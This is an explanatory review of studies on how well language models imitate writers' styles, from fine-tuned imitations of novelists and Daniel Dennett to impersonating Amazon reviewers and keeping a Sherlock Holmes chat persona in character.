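The researchers suspected that clichés made the prompted models' writing recognizable as AI-generated. They had Claude Opus 4.1 list the clichés in each excerpt, then two researchers independently checked the list and kept only the phrases that both considered clichés. Cliché density, the percentage of an excerpt's words that belong to such phrases, had a correlation of 0.60 with the detector's score.

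The MFA-trained readers also tended to reject excerpts with high detector scores. Chakrabarty and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of this link was due to cliché density. The share was 16.4% in the prompted excerpts and 1.3% after fine-tuning, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning removes the models' stylistic quirks instead of hiding them.

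Clichés probably did put readers off, but they explain only 16.4% of the effect, and all the features in the analysis together explain only about a quarter. The 1.3% figure is also weak evidence, because only one fine-tuned excerpt was flagged, which left hardly any difference in detectability to analyse.

The readers' comments suggest some differences that counting clichés doesn't capture. In one of Díaz's stories, the narrator's fiancée discovers that he has cheated on her with fifty women. He tells the story in a fast, slangy mixture of English and Spanish, and leaves most of the guilt unsaid. Gemini's prompted version ends with a long confession that includes a "suffocating blanket of remorse". One reader complained that it spells out what readers should conclude. The fine-tuned version includes the line "Let's be honest: You were sloppy", addressed to the narrator, and ends with the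 woman crying in the bathroom. All three MFA-trained judges thought it was closer to Díaz than the human excerpt was, and one found "less of a personal, barbed voice" in the human excerpt.

Something similar happened with Ottessa Moshfegh's *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*. Its narrator watches a tape of a woman who looks like her lost friend Reva leaping from the burning North Tower, and feels awe. In Gemini's version she refers to "my dear Reva" and has a gaping hole in her soul. In the fine-tuned version she doesn't cry, says she wasn't hurt, and admires the woman. But prompting didn't always soften the narrator, since Claude's prompted version gave her a "sick surge of envy".

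How a narrator responds to a friend's death reflects personality as well as style. In these samples, which the researchers chose as illustrations, fine-tuning seems to have reproduced some of the narrators' temperament along with their vocabulary. Nobody scored the two separately, so we can't tell from the experiment how often this happened.

The experiment narrows down the cause of the generic prose. GPT-4o performed poorly with 20 excerpts in its prompt and well after training on the author's books, so a network of this kind can produce good imitations. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's polite default manner to restrictions from post-training, and point out that the fine-tuned imitation of Tony Tulathimutte was suitably profane. The experiment didn't include a prompted base model, which would have tested this explanation. Fine-tuning also exposes a model to far more of an author's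 work than any of the prompts did, which could account for some of the improvement.

### Differences between authors

Readers judged the fine-tuned model closer to the original than the human writers for 29 of the 30 authors. The share of pairs in which they chose the model ranged from 18% for Tulathimutte to 98% for Roxane Gay, and was only 51% for Ernaux. When they judged quality, the share varied less, from 49% for Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee to 92% for Cheryl Strayed.

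Tulathimutte's result is odd because readers slightly preferred the model's excerpt for quality, at 55%. The three MFA-trained readers who compared its quality with one human version's all preferred it, two for its narrative voice and the third mainly for its ending and its handling of the anticlimax. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that some idiosyncratic voices are hard to imitate. Another possibility is that the excerpt was closer to other pages of Tulathimutte's than to the one passage readers compared it with. An imitation could capture an author's general manner and still lose that comparison.

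Each author's figure is based on 72 judgements, 63 of them by general readers, but all 72 concern the same machine-written excerpt. A second excerpt from the model could have produced quite a different result. The overall result is more reliable because it covers thirty excerpts, though the statistical analysis accounts only for differences between readers, not for chance variation between excerpts.

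The amount of training text made no detectable difference. It ranged from about 0.9 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for Tulathimutte, who had published two books, to 10.9 million for Orhan Pamuk. The amount explained about 1.5% of the variation in likeness and 0.3% of the variation in quality. The results for individual authors were so noisy that only a strong relationship would have shown up. Even the smallest training sets contained whole books, so the experiment doesn't show that a few pages would be enough.

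Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, while the human writers would have earned $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. Dhillon, in the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), calls copying a writer's voice "easy to scale". But the $81 excludes the work of planning a novel and joining and editing the excerpts, and readers judged nothing longer than 450 words.

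Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that training a model on one author's books to imitate that author should not count as fair use under American copyright law, because the imitations could replace the author's work in the market. The law doesn't protect style, so their argument depends on the books being copied for training.

### A contest without the author

The fine-tuned model beat other imitators, but that doesn't show it matched the authors. A reader can judge one excerpt closer to Han Kang's writing than another even if neither is very close. The experiment never asked readers to pick the real passage from a pair, and it didn't apply the word-frequency tests that distinguished GPT-4o's prompted imitations of Hemingway from his own prose.

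The human writers were also not specialists in pastiche. They were skilled, and several have since won fellowships or publishing contracts, but creative-writing programmes mostly train people to develop their own voice. Someone who had studied one author for years, as Albala had, might have done better against the fine-tuned model.

Readers of short excerpts miss faults that appear only over many pages, such as the repetition in Claude's imitations of Whitman. A fine-tuned model might also use Díaz's favourite slang in every paragraph of a longer story, and someone reading a single page would not notice.

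The supplied content matters most for the question of personality. Each imitator worked from a description of who was present, what they did and often how they felt, and the description could include the original's wording. In the passage from Colson Whitehead's *The Underground Railroad*, the speaker calls America's foundations "murder, theft, and cruelty". The same three nouns appear in one human imitation and in the fine-tuned one, presumably because the description contained them. Whitehead had already decided what the speaker believes about America, and the imitators had to find a way of saying it. This tests less of his voice than asking what one of his characters would say about something new.

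The study tested only models from 2024. In the first version of the paper, Chakrabarty and colleagues predicted that later models would give the same results, because model prose had remained uniform. That prediction may be wrong for prompting, since models have become far more capable in other ways.

The latest version of the study cites two pieces of journalism as support. In a *New York Times* quiz in March 2026, more than 86,000 readers compared passages by AI and by people, and 54% preferred the AI's. The novelist Vauhini Vara wrote in *The New Yorker* about accomplished novelists who struggled to tell fine-tuned imitations from human writing. The quiz is consistent with the preference for AI prose among the study's general readers, but it did not measure how closely the AI imitated an author. Vara's article is more relevant to imitation, though neither piece repeats the study's experiment.

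### Picking out Daniel Dennett

An earlier experiment included the author himself and came closer to testing whether a model can reproduce an author's thought. Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions. They collected four answers from the model to each question, and participants tried to pick out Dennett's from the five.

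*Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) reports 425 participants, including 25 experts on Dennett's work. The experts were right 51% of the time, while people with no background in philosophy did about as well as chance, which was 20%. *From Text to Discovery* (2026) notes that the experts beat chance, but less clearly than expected.

Guessing among five answers would give a score of 20%, so the experts' 51% shows real ability. The four machine answers shared the other 49% of their choices, about 12% each on average, which means the experts were about four times as likely to choose Dennett's answer as a given answer from the model. Still, experts who had read a great deal of Dennett picked a machine's answer nearly half the time.

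This test is harder than the contest between imitators because the model's answers competed with Dennett's own, and the model had to produce the content as well as the style. A good answer to a philosophical question requires a position and an argument, and an expert could reject an answer because Dennett would never have argued that way.

Yet the experiment doesn't separate thought from style. An expert might have recognised Dennett by a turn of phrase. Dennett had also probably written about many of the issues, so the model could have restated views from its training data without working out what he would think about an unfamiliar problem. And a model's answer can fool an expert even if Dennett would not accept it. To test whether the model reproduced his thinking, the researchers would have to ask Dennett to judge the content of each answer, or find questions on which his view could not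 be guessed from his books.

Even with these limits, the result is evidence that a model can copy more than the surface of a voice. GPT-3 was much weaker than GPT-4o, yet after fine-tuning it produced opinions that specialists often mistook for Dennett's. A philosopher who has explained his views in print for decades may be easier to imitate than a novelist's character, whose values the reader has to infer from what the character does.

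### Models trained on one author and nothing else

GPT-4o and GPT-3 had read a large amount of other text before they were fine-tuned. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed that advantage by training small models from scratch, each on one of eight authors: Jane Austen, Charles Dickens, Herman Melville, Mark Twain, H. G. Wells, F. Scott Fitzgerald, L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson. Each model used the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and learned from about 643,000 tokens, with one book held back for testing.

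The test measured how well each model predicted the held-back books, using a score called cross-entropy loss. If p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token that actually appears, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on for N tokens, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower loss means better prediction. The researchers stopped training when the loss on the training text reached 3, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token. They ran the procedure ten times with different random choices of books and passages. In every run, the model trained on an author predicted that author's held-back book better than the other models did.

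The same losses give a distance between two authors. In an invented example, an Austen model has a loss of 4.0 on Austen and 5.0 on Melville, while a Melville model has a loss of 4.2 on Melville and 5.0 on Austen. The loss is higher on the other author by 1.0 for the Austen model and 0.8 for the Melville model, and the distance is the average of these differences, 0.9. In the real results, Baum and Thompson, who both wrote books about the land of Oz, were relatively close.

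The fifteenth Oz book appeared under Baum's name, but scholars now attribute it to Thompson, and her model predicted it better than his did. The two models also correctly attributed a non-Oz book by each author, so they had learned more than the subject matter of Oz.

Stropkay and colleagues then retrained the models on altered texts. The models still reliably distinguished six of the eight authors when the function words were hidden, five when only the function words were left, and three when only the part of speech of each word was left. All the altered versions worked less well than the full text. This agrees with Hicke and Mimno's finding that function words carry only part of an author's style, and it helps explain why instructions such as "use short sentences" capture so little of it.

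These models had no assistant persona to interfere, and a handful of books was enough for them to learn an author's habits. But the experiment tested prediction, and a model can predict Austen's sentences better than Melville's without being able to write a chapter in either author's style.

In *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts*, Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues (2025) tested writing, but only one sentence at a time. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a small model with openly available weights, on sentences by Dickens, Austen, Twain, Melville and Louisa May Alcott, each beginning with a tag that identified its author. Given just a tag and one or two opening words, the fine-tuned model then produced a sentence in that author's manner.

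A separate classifier, trained on genuine sentences, identified the intended author for 82% of the generated sentences about which it was confident. But Rezaei and colleagues found that it recognised Dickens partly by names such as Oliver and Dora, and Melville partly by "Captain" and "whale". A sentence about a captain could therefore count as a successful imitation of Melville even if it lacked his style. Chakrabarty and colleagues' contest was a harder test, because readers compared excerpts that contained the same characters and events.

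### Imitating fine-tuning without changing the model

Training and storing a separate model for every writer becomes expensive for a service with thousands of them. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Dhillon worked on, addresses this problem by leaving the model's weights unchanged and adjusting its predictions as it generates text.

The method first takes a sample of the writer's text and compares the model's prediction at each position with the word the writer used. Suppose the writer used "upon" where the model gave "upon" a probability of 10% and "on" 80%. The correction is +0.9 for "upon", −0.8 for "on", and a total of −0.1 for everything else. Ordinary fine-tuning would use such errors to change the weights, which would affect predictions in other texts.

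Zhang and colleagues estimate that effect directly. They run the model several times on both the sample and the new request, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and record which predictions rise and fall together. If a change at some point in the sample tends to go with a change in the new text, the method carries the correction across. In symbols,

new scores = old scores + η Σ M r

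where r is the correction at one position in the sample, M is the estimated link between that position and the new text, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The sum runs over all positions in the sample, and the model turns the new scores into probabilities for the next word.

The experiments covered titles of research papers, news headlines and rewritten tweets, each in the style of a particular person. For paper titles with the model Qwen3-8B, prompting with five examples scored 0.372 for word overlap with the person's real title, fine-tuning scored 0.461 and the new method scored 0.440. But on average over the three tasks, the new method did slightly better than fine-tuning.

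This fits the literary experiment, where examples in the prompt also did less than training on the same writer. A prompt lets the model read the examples but doesn't measure how far the model's predictions are from what the writer wrote. But the scores can't show how much of the gain is voice. A generated title may share more words with the real one because the model better predicts the researcher's topic, even if anyone could have phrased it that way.

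## One hundred product reviewers: imitating people who are not famous

Most people who want a model to write in their own voice have never published a book. They can paste in a few emails or blog posts, but the model has probably read little else by them. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested this situation with 100 people who had reviewed products on Amazon. The researchers were worried about fraud, and someone who wants to pass as another person online is more likely to paste samples into a chatbot than to train a model.

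The researchers started from a public collection of 21,347 reviews by 3,227 people, each review about 700 words long. They chose the 100 people whose reviews were most alike in style, took six reviews by each person, and split them into two sets of three. A model read one set and wrote a new review of 600 to 900 words about a product in a category that the set didn't cover. The change of category matters because two reviews of toasters, for example, could resemble each other just because they describe the same kind of product.

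Six models from late 2025 did this for both sets under two prompts, producing 400 reviews per model and 2,400 in all. The simple prompt told the model to learn the person's writing style and write the review. The detailed prompt told the model to match sentence rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone, and not to copy sentences or phrases.

### A pass mark for imitation

To choose a measure of resemblance, Gupta and Ishihara tested six style embeddings on genuine reviews. They picked a version of LUAR, an embedding trained on Reddit posts, because it best distinguished pairs of reviews by one person from pairs by two people. The average cosine distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between two by different people. An imitation passed if its distance from the person's reviews was below 0.265, the cut-off that best separated the two kinds of pair.

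The pass mark was lenient for these 100 people because it came from a much larger group of reviewers. Each person's six reviews were only 0.131 apart on average, so an imitation at a distance of 0.26 passed even though it was twice as far from the person's reviews as those reviews were from one another.

The table gives each model's results as two figures, first for the simple prompt and then for the detailed one. The last column counts sentences that exactly match a sentence in the samples.

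| Model | Average distance | Passed | Copied sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.305 / 0.296 | 29% / 36% | 743 / 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.385 / 0.370 | 2% / 3% | 11 / 17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.448 / 0.450 | 0% / 0% | 2 / 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.466 / 0.451 | 0% / 0% | 13 / 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.447 / 0.532 | 3% / 0% | 38 / 2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.487 / 0.480 | 0% / 0% | 34 / 47 |

Over both prompts, Gemini passed 32.5% of the time, Claude passed 2.5% of the time, and neither version of GPT-5.2 ever passed. By average distance, GPT-5.2's imitations were less like the reviewer's own writing than a review by a random stranger would have been.

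The detailed prompt changed the average distance by less than 0.02 for five of the models and made Grok clearly worse. The prompt added both stylistic guidance and a ban on copying, so the guidance may have helped a little while the ban hurt. Either way, telling a model to match someone's sentence rhythm does little good if the model can't identify that rhythm.

### Copying a sentence and writing like its author

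Gemini's lead looks much less impressive once copying is taken into account, as the last column of the table shows. Under the simple prompt, it copied 743 whole sentences into 200 reviews, nearly four per review, and explicitly banning copying only reduced this to 690. As a baseline, Gupta and Ishihara compared each person's two sets of genuine reviews and found 58 exact matches across all 100 people.

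Gemini also adapted sentences. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini's imitation contains "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". Gupta and Ishihara scored such pairs by the three-word sequences they share:

overlap = sequences in both sentences / different sequences in either sentence

The reviewer's sentence has seven such sequences, Gemini's has eight, and five are shared. Together the sentences have ten distinct sequences, so the overlap is 5/10, or 0.5. Averaged across reviewers, the most similar pair of sentences had an overlap of about 0.9 in Gemini's reviews, compared with 0.33 between the reviewers' own texts.

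The original sentence is a complaint about one company. To imitate this reviewer writing about a coffee maker, a model has to decide what would annoy them about it and word the complaint with the same impatience. Gemini kept the original complaint and changed the noun. A style embedding measures a low distance between such a sentence and the reviewer's writing because the reviewer wrote most of it. Gupta and Ishihara conclude that reuse accounts for most of Gemini's apparent success. They report no score for Gemini's reviews with the copied sentences removed, so Gemini may also have done some genuine imitation.

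A good imitation should include some repetition, because people have favourite phrases. Gemini copied the sentence "And THAT is all that matters to me", which the reviewer who wrote it might well use again. Gupta and Ishihara point out that the other five models reused fewer phrases than the reviewers did. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because the human baseline covers 1.5 times as much text as each model's figure. Adjusting for length reduces the 58 human matches to about 39, which is close to the figures for Grok and DeepSeek under the simple prompt. Claude and the two versions of GPT-5.2 were still well below that.

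Human forgers can also copy a habit without understanding it. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and sent emails in her name to her family and friends for almost three years. He noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists could tell his emails from hers because his semicolons served a different grammatical function.

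### Which reviewers were easier to imitate

The models were best at imitating people who wrote consistently. Gupta and Ishihara ranked the reviewers by how close together their six reviews were and by how close the imitations came, and correlated the rankings. The correlation was 0.66 for Gemini, 0.51 for Claude and around 0.4 for Grok and both versions of GPT-5.2. For DeepSeek it was weaker and not statistically significant. Part of the relationship may be geometric, because a text tends to be further on average from scattered points than from tightly grouped ones.

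Reviewers whose style was far from everyone else's were not reliably easier or harder to imitate, so long as their own reviews resembled each other. This makes sense if people are hard to imitate because their writing varies. Someone who is chatty about books and curt about kitchen appliances has a pattern that an imitator must work out, and three reviews may be too few to reveal it.

Since Gupta and Ishihara picked the most consistent people in the collection, most reviewers would probably be harder to imitate than these 100.

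### Further from the target than a stranger

If an imitation is less like its target than a stranger's review is, it must have something wrong with it besides missing the target's habits. Sawant (2026) investigated this in *PersonalBench* with 50 bloggers and Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model much smaller than the leading ones. Sawant also used LUAR but reported similarity, so higher scores mean a closer match. Sets of posts by the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.756, and sets by two different bloggers 0.626. The model's posts scored 0.484 without any information about the blogger and 0.508 with five sample posts. The samples therefore moved the model about 9% of the way from its default style to the blogger's.

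The model varied its style from person to person, but only within a range of its own. When Sawant compared the model's posts only with one another, posts meant for the same blogger were more alike than posts meant for different bloggers in 92% of comparisons. Some of this similarity must come from subject matter, since every request summarized a real post by the blogger in question. Still, the result resembles Mikros's for Hemingway and Shelley, where the imitations of each author grouped together but stayed apart from the originals.

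In one of Sawant's examples, the mismatch goes beyond wording. A religious blogger had posted a poem by John Henry Newman, with full attribution and some personal notes. The model was given a profile of the blogger's style and told only that the post reflected on a poem about reverence and redemption. It mentioned the First Sunday of Advent, which suited the blogger, but it also invented an anonymous poem, supposedly found in an old prayer book. This happened partly because the request didn't name the poem. Still, this blogger habitually quotes real poets with care, and making up a poem goes against that habit.

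A model judge listed five traits of each blogger's style and checked the posts for them. It found 54% of the traits in imitations written from a profile, but only 43% in the bloggers' own posts. Sawant explains that writing the profile and listing the traits are the same task, so the judge rewarded the imitator for following a list much like the judge's own. Real people don't display all their traits in every post.

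Gupta and Ishihara also found that a classifier using only counts of words and word pairs could sort reviews into seven groups, one for each model and one for humans, with 87% accuracy. Its most useful features were mainly contractions such as "I've" and "it's". Several contractions appear twice in the list of these features, probably once with a straight apostrophe and once with a curly one, so the classifier may have relied partly on typography.

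### News, email, forums and blogs

Results vary widely with the kind of writing. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models from 2024 and 2025 could imitate 400 ordinary writers: journalists, employees of the energy company Enron, Reddit users and bloggers. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of a real text by that person. A verifier, a program trained to judge whether two texts have the same author, then compared the imitation with the real text. Four of the models also wrote from the summary alone. The table shows how often the verifier judged that the imitation and the real text had the same author.

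| Kind of writing | With five samples | With no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blog posts | 17–21% | 8–10% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate a person's style in structured writing but struggle with informal writing. The right-hand column casts doubt on the first claim. The verifier accepted 93% of news articles written by a model that had seen none of the journalist's writing and so couldn't have been imitating the journalist's style. The verifier was probably responding to the subject and to the conventions of news writing. Writing samples did help with emails on another test, where they raised the rate at which a program ranked the right person among its top five candidates from about 28% to about 60%.

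Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference. Choosing samples on the same subject as the new text made the results worse, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a narrow selection shows less of the person's range. A detector of machine-written text also flagged most of the imitations.

Forensic comparison can still distinguish most imitations from the originals. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o imitate people's emails, text messages and tweets, then tested the results with six authorship verification methods. The methods rejected most of the imitations, however elaborate the prompt, partly because the imitations were less repetitive than human writing.

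### Steering a model towards a person's style

Samples in a prompt may contain information about a person's style that the model fails to use. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) tried to apply that information more directly. Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, without changing its weights.

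The method takes text in the person's style and has a model reverse one aspect of it, for example by making figurative language literal. Subtracting the average activations for the reversed version from those for the original gives a direction, s. While the model writes, the method adds a multiple of this direction to its activations, h:

new h = h + α s

With only two activations, the original might give (3, 1) and the literal version (1, 2), so s would be (2, −1). With α at 0.5, activations of (0, 4) would become (1, 3.5). A larger α strengthens the style but eventually ruins the text, so the method searches for a suitable value each time.

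Tran and colleagues combined four directions, for figurative language, tone, perspective and structure. GPT-4.1 judged that a rewrite had mainly changed the intended aspect 98.5% of the time for vocabulary, but 64% for perspective and only 26% for structure. The parts of a voice beyond word choice are hard to isolate because changing the order of an argument, for example, also disturbs its tone and wording, while a word can be swapped without changing the rest of the passage.

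The task was to rewrite a text in the style of another person's writing sample. On Reddit posts, a plain prompt to the small model Llama 3.2 3B produced a LUAR style score of 0.85, compared with 0.66 for steering. But with the plain prompt, the model had largely reproduced the sample, so the best style score again came from copying. The plain prompt's output had an overlap of 0.59 with the sample, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 for steering, and was on average 23 times as long as the text it was supposed to rewrite.

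Human judges preferred steering to TinyStyler, an earlier trained system, in 62% of the cases where they had a preference. Steering is therefore promising, but nobody has shown that its output could pass as the person's own. Tran and colleagues tested it only on models with three or four billion weights, far smaller than those in Gupta and Ishihara's experiment.

### Editing a draft to sound like oneself

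People can also let a model write a first draft and then put their own voice back in. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 81 people on tasks where a personal voice matters, such as wedding vows, apologies and condolence letters. The participants wrote two pieces alone. For the others, they made notes, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the notes into a draft, and they edited the draft until it sounded like them.

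Baumler and colleagues used LUAR to compare the texts and reported the differences as effect sizes, which divide the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. Editing made the drafts more like the editor's unaided writing (0.55) and less like model text (0.41). It also moved each draft more towards its editor's own style than towards other participants' styles.

The edited texts were still much closer to model text than to their editors' unaided writing (effect size 1.43). Edited texts by different people were also more alike than those people's unaided texts (effect size 1.42). A typical edited text even resembled other people's edited texts more than it resembled its own editor's unaided writing.

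One of the more successful editors was apologising to a friend for shouting at her in an Italian restaurant. This participant changed the American spellings to British ones and admitted to "causing a bit of a scene in the restaurant to put it mildly!" A less successful one, editing wedding vows, replaced "quick wit" with "love" in a list of the partner's virtues and made only a few other small changes.

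The participants either didn't notice the remaining sameness or didn't mind it. They rated the edited texts as just as true to their own style as the ones they wrote alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would rather work this way in future. They may have missed patterns in the model's writing that LUAR detected. But they had supplied the notes behind each draft, and they reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts. If people recognise themselves mainly in what a text says, they could reasonably feel that the apology was theirs even though the model supplied much of the wording.

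The measured gap may also be too large, because people wrote their unaided pieces for different tasks, and an apology differs from a wedding speech even when the same person writes both. The study included no readers who knew the participants. A friend would judge better than LUAR or the writer whether an apology sounds like the person who sent it.

### Whether fame helps

Wang and colleagues suggest that public figures and fictional characters are easier to imitate because models have read so much by and about them. The experiments with Hemingway and with Amazon reviewers can't show whether this is true, since they used different models, measures and amounts of sample text. Kirilloff and Carroll's theory about Austen and Dickens suggests that fame could make imitation harder, because a famous author's imitators may mislead the model. The models may also have seen some of the Amazon reviewers'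 writing in training, since the reviews had been public for years.

In a more direct test, Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forum where each was active, but no writing samples, and asked for two comments in each person's style. They then had the same model guess who had written each comment.

Opus 5.5 attributed at least one imitation to the right person for 74 (45%) of the 166 accounts that it both rated as familiar and could identify from real comments. It did so for 9 of the 219 familiar accounts that it couldn't identify from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that it neither knew nor could identify. The model could therefore imitate some people recognisably from memory alone, but knowing of a person was rarely enough without also knowing how they wrote.

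How well a model recognizes someone's writing seems to depend on how much of it the model was trained on, rather than on whether the person is famous in the ordinary sense. Claude Fable 5.2 identified 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in a forum over the previous year, but only 2% of comments by people who had not posted there in that time. A model may therefore recognize a prolific poster on a programming forum more easily than a minor novelist.

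The imitation test was easy in some respects. Opus 5.5 both wrote the imitations and judged them, so it might have recognised its own caricature of a person, or simply that person's favourite topic. Desai and colleagues neither asked human readers nor measured how far the imitations were from the real comments.

They also gave the model no samples, whereas Gupta and Ishihara did. But Gupta and Ishihara generated their reviews in December 2025 and January 2026, and none of these researchers has tested how closely a model from late 2026 can imitate a stranger from a few pages of their writing. The newest models are much better at recognising writers they have read, but to imitate someone they have never read, they have to rely on what they can learn from the samples.

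## Sherlock Holmes as a chat persona: staying in character over a long conversation

Someone chatting with Sherlock Holmes may send dozens of messages, and the model has to stay in character as Holmes in every reply, whereas a short story or a product review ends after a page or two. The model usually works from a character profile. *OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two profiles of Holmes, a full one of about 1,800 tokens and a brief one of about 80.

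The full profile covers Holmes's identity, personality, knowledge, style and history. It describes him as intellectually arrogant and aware of it. He swings between manic energy during cases and lethargy between them. He avoids emotional language, describes feelings in clinical terms, and is deliberately ignorant of astronomy. The brief profile includes his name, his address and his friendship with Watson, and describes him as analytical, arrogant and often socially detached.

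### Two replies to one client

Suppose a young woman tells Holmes that her brother went out on Tuesday to watch an eclipse of the moon and never came home. It was a frosty night, but he left his overcoat on its peg. She is frightened and asks whether Holmes can help. Both of the following replies are invented. The first is a generic chat model's answer in Victorian dress:

> My dear lady, I am so very sorry to hear of your distress. Pray take a seat. An eclipse of the moon, as you may know, occurs when the earth passes between the moon and the sun, so your brother would have wanted a clear view of the sky. Let us examine the facts together, one step at a time. The game is afoot, and you are not alone!

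The second follows the full profile:

> Sit nearer the fire. Your hand is shaking, and I need you to be exact. The moon interests me only for how dark it left the lane. A man who means to stand in a field for two hours in a frost takes his overcoat. Your brother left his on the peg, so he was going indoors, and not far. The police have missed that, naturally. Watson, your hat! I have spent nine days on that sofa, and at last I have something to think about.

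The generic reply loses the arrogance, because its Holmes offers to examine the facts together with his client, while the profile's Holmes assumes the police have missed what he has seen. The generic reply also replaces the swing from lethargy to energy with "The game is afoot", a line from "The Abbey Grange", whereas the profile's Holmes gets up after nine days on the sofa and calls for Watson's hat. The generic Holmes says he is sorry for the woman's distress. The profile's Holmes observes, as a doctor might, that her hand is shaking, and gives her a practical reason to sit by the fire.

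The generic reply also explains what an eclipse is. In *A Study in Scarlet* (1887), Watson tells Holmes about the solar system, and Holmes says he will do his best to forget it because it makes no difference to his work. The trait to imitate is therefore contempt for useless facts more than ignorance. A Holmes who politely apologised for knowing nothing about eclipses would still be out of character.

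Perhaps the most serious loss in the generic Holmes is the reasoning. He promises to examine the facts but doesn't, while the other Holmes draws a conclusion from the overcoat.

The full profile has gaps too. It mentions his loyalty to Watson but not his kindness to frightened clients such as Helen Stoner. A reply that didn't offer such a client a seat by the fire would fit the profile just as well but be less like Holmes.

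### What a full profile adds

Xu and colleagues measured how much the full profile helps. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from 2024, play 50 characters from novels, plays and biographies. It held 50 conversations as each character with the full profile and 50 with the brief one. GPT-5.1 scored five parts of each character from 0 to 100.

| Part of the character | Full profile | Brief profile | Difference |
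|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 85.3 | 80.1 | 5.2 |
| Personality | 78.6 | 65.8 | 12.8 |
| Style | 76.2 | 57.9 | 18.3 |
| History | 68.5 | 42.8 | 25.7 |
| Knowledge | 72.4 | 43.9 | 28.5 |

Personality scores fall less than style or knowledge scores when the profile is shortened, as expected, because the brief profiles keep the main personality traits and drop most of the facts. The scores with the full profile are more informative. Personality scored higher there than style, knowledge or history, which counts against the idea that it is the hardest part to imitate. But it is much easier for a judge to see that Holmes is arrogant than to tell whether he is arrogant in the right places.

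The researchers also measured how certain the model was of each next token when it had the full profile. They used entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gives to the possible next tokens. The entropy, H, is 0 if one token is certain. In role-play the values formed two clusters, one averaging 0.31, which is close to certainty, and the other 2.15, which is like choosing among eight or nine equally likely tokens. For example, a model with the full profile should be nearly certain that "ash" comes after "I have written a monograph on tobacco", but Holmes could begin his answer to "Good morning" in many ways.

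Xu and colleagues call the near-certain positions character-critical. After training, 38% of the tokens were character-critical, 42% were clearly generic, and the rest lay in between. So the character depends on more than a few key words, even though much of what he says is conversational filler.

When the researchers labelled 100 of the near-certain tokens by hand, they classed 72 as terms from the character's special knowledge, 15 as catchphrases or marks of style, and 13 as expressions of values. Surprisingly, all 100 fitted one of these groups, even though language models are also nearly certain of many ordinary words, such as the "of" after "instead". If the labels are right, the profile determines what Holmes knows far more often than what he values. But the model was most certain when the conversation turned to moral judgements and least certain in casual chat, so a user who only makes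 small talk with Holmes gives his personality little chance to appear.

### One model as teacher and student

Xu and colleagues used the difference between the profiles to train the model, in a method they call self-distillation. The same model acts as the teacher, with the full profile, and as the student, with a shorter one. The student writes Holmes's reply to the conversation so far. The teacher then calculates the probabilities it would have given at each token of this reply. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, so the student gradually comes to answer as if it had the full profile.

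In the last two of the three rounds of training, the student is given only the character's identity and personality, and has to store the knowledge, style and history in its weights. After each step, the teacher's weights become 99.5% of their old values plus 0.5% of the student's, so the teacher changes slowly and gives the student a fairly steady target.

There are two ways to measure the gap between the teacher's probabilities, T, and the student's, S. Both are versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and each adds up a term for every possible next token:

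forward = Σ T ln(T / S)

reverse = Σ S ln(S / T)

Suppose that after "my dear" the teacher gives "Watson" and "fellow" a probability of 49.5% each and "friend" 1%. A student that gives "Watson" 98% and the other two words 1% each has a reverse divergence of 0.63 and a forward divergence of 1.59. A student that gives all three words a third each has a reverse divergence of 0.91 and a forward divergence of 0.36. The reverse divergence is higher for the student that often says "friend", which the teacher would hardly ever say, and the forward divergence is higher for the student that rarely says "fellow".

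The method relies mainly on the reverse version where the teacher is certain, so that the student learns the exact word, and on the forward version elsewhere, so that Holmes doesn't greet everyone the same way. Using only one version lowered the average score on a standard role-playing benchmark from 3.51 out of 5 to 3.37 or 3.38. These differences are small, and the researchers trained each version only once.

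### From the tenth turn to the sixtieth

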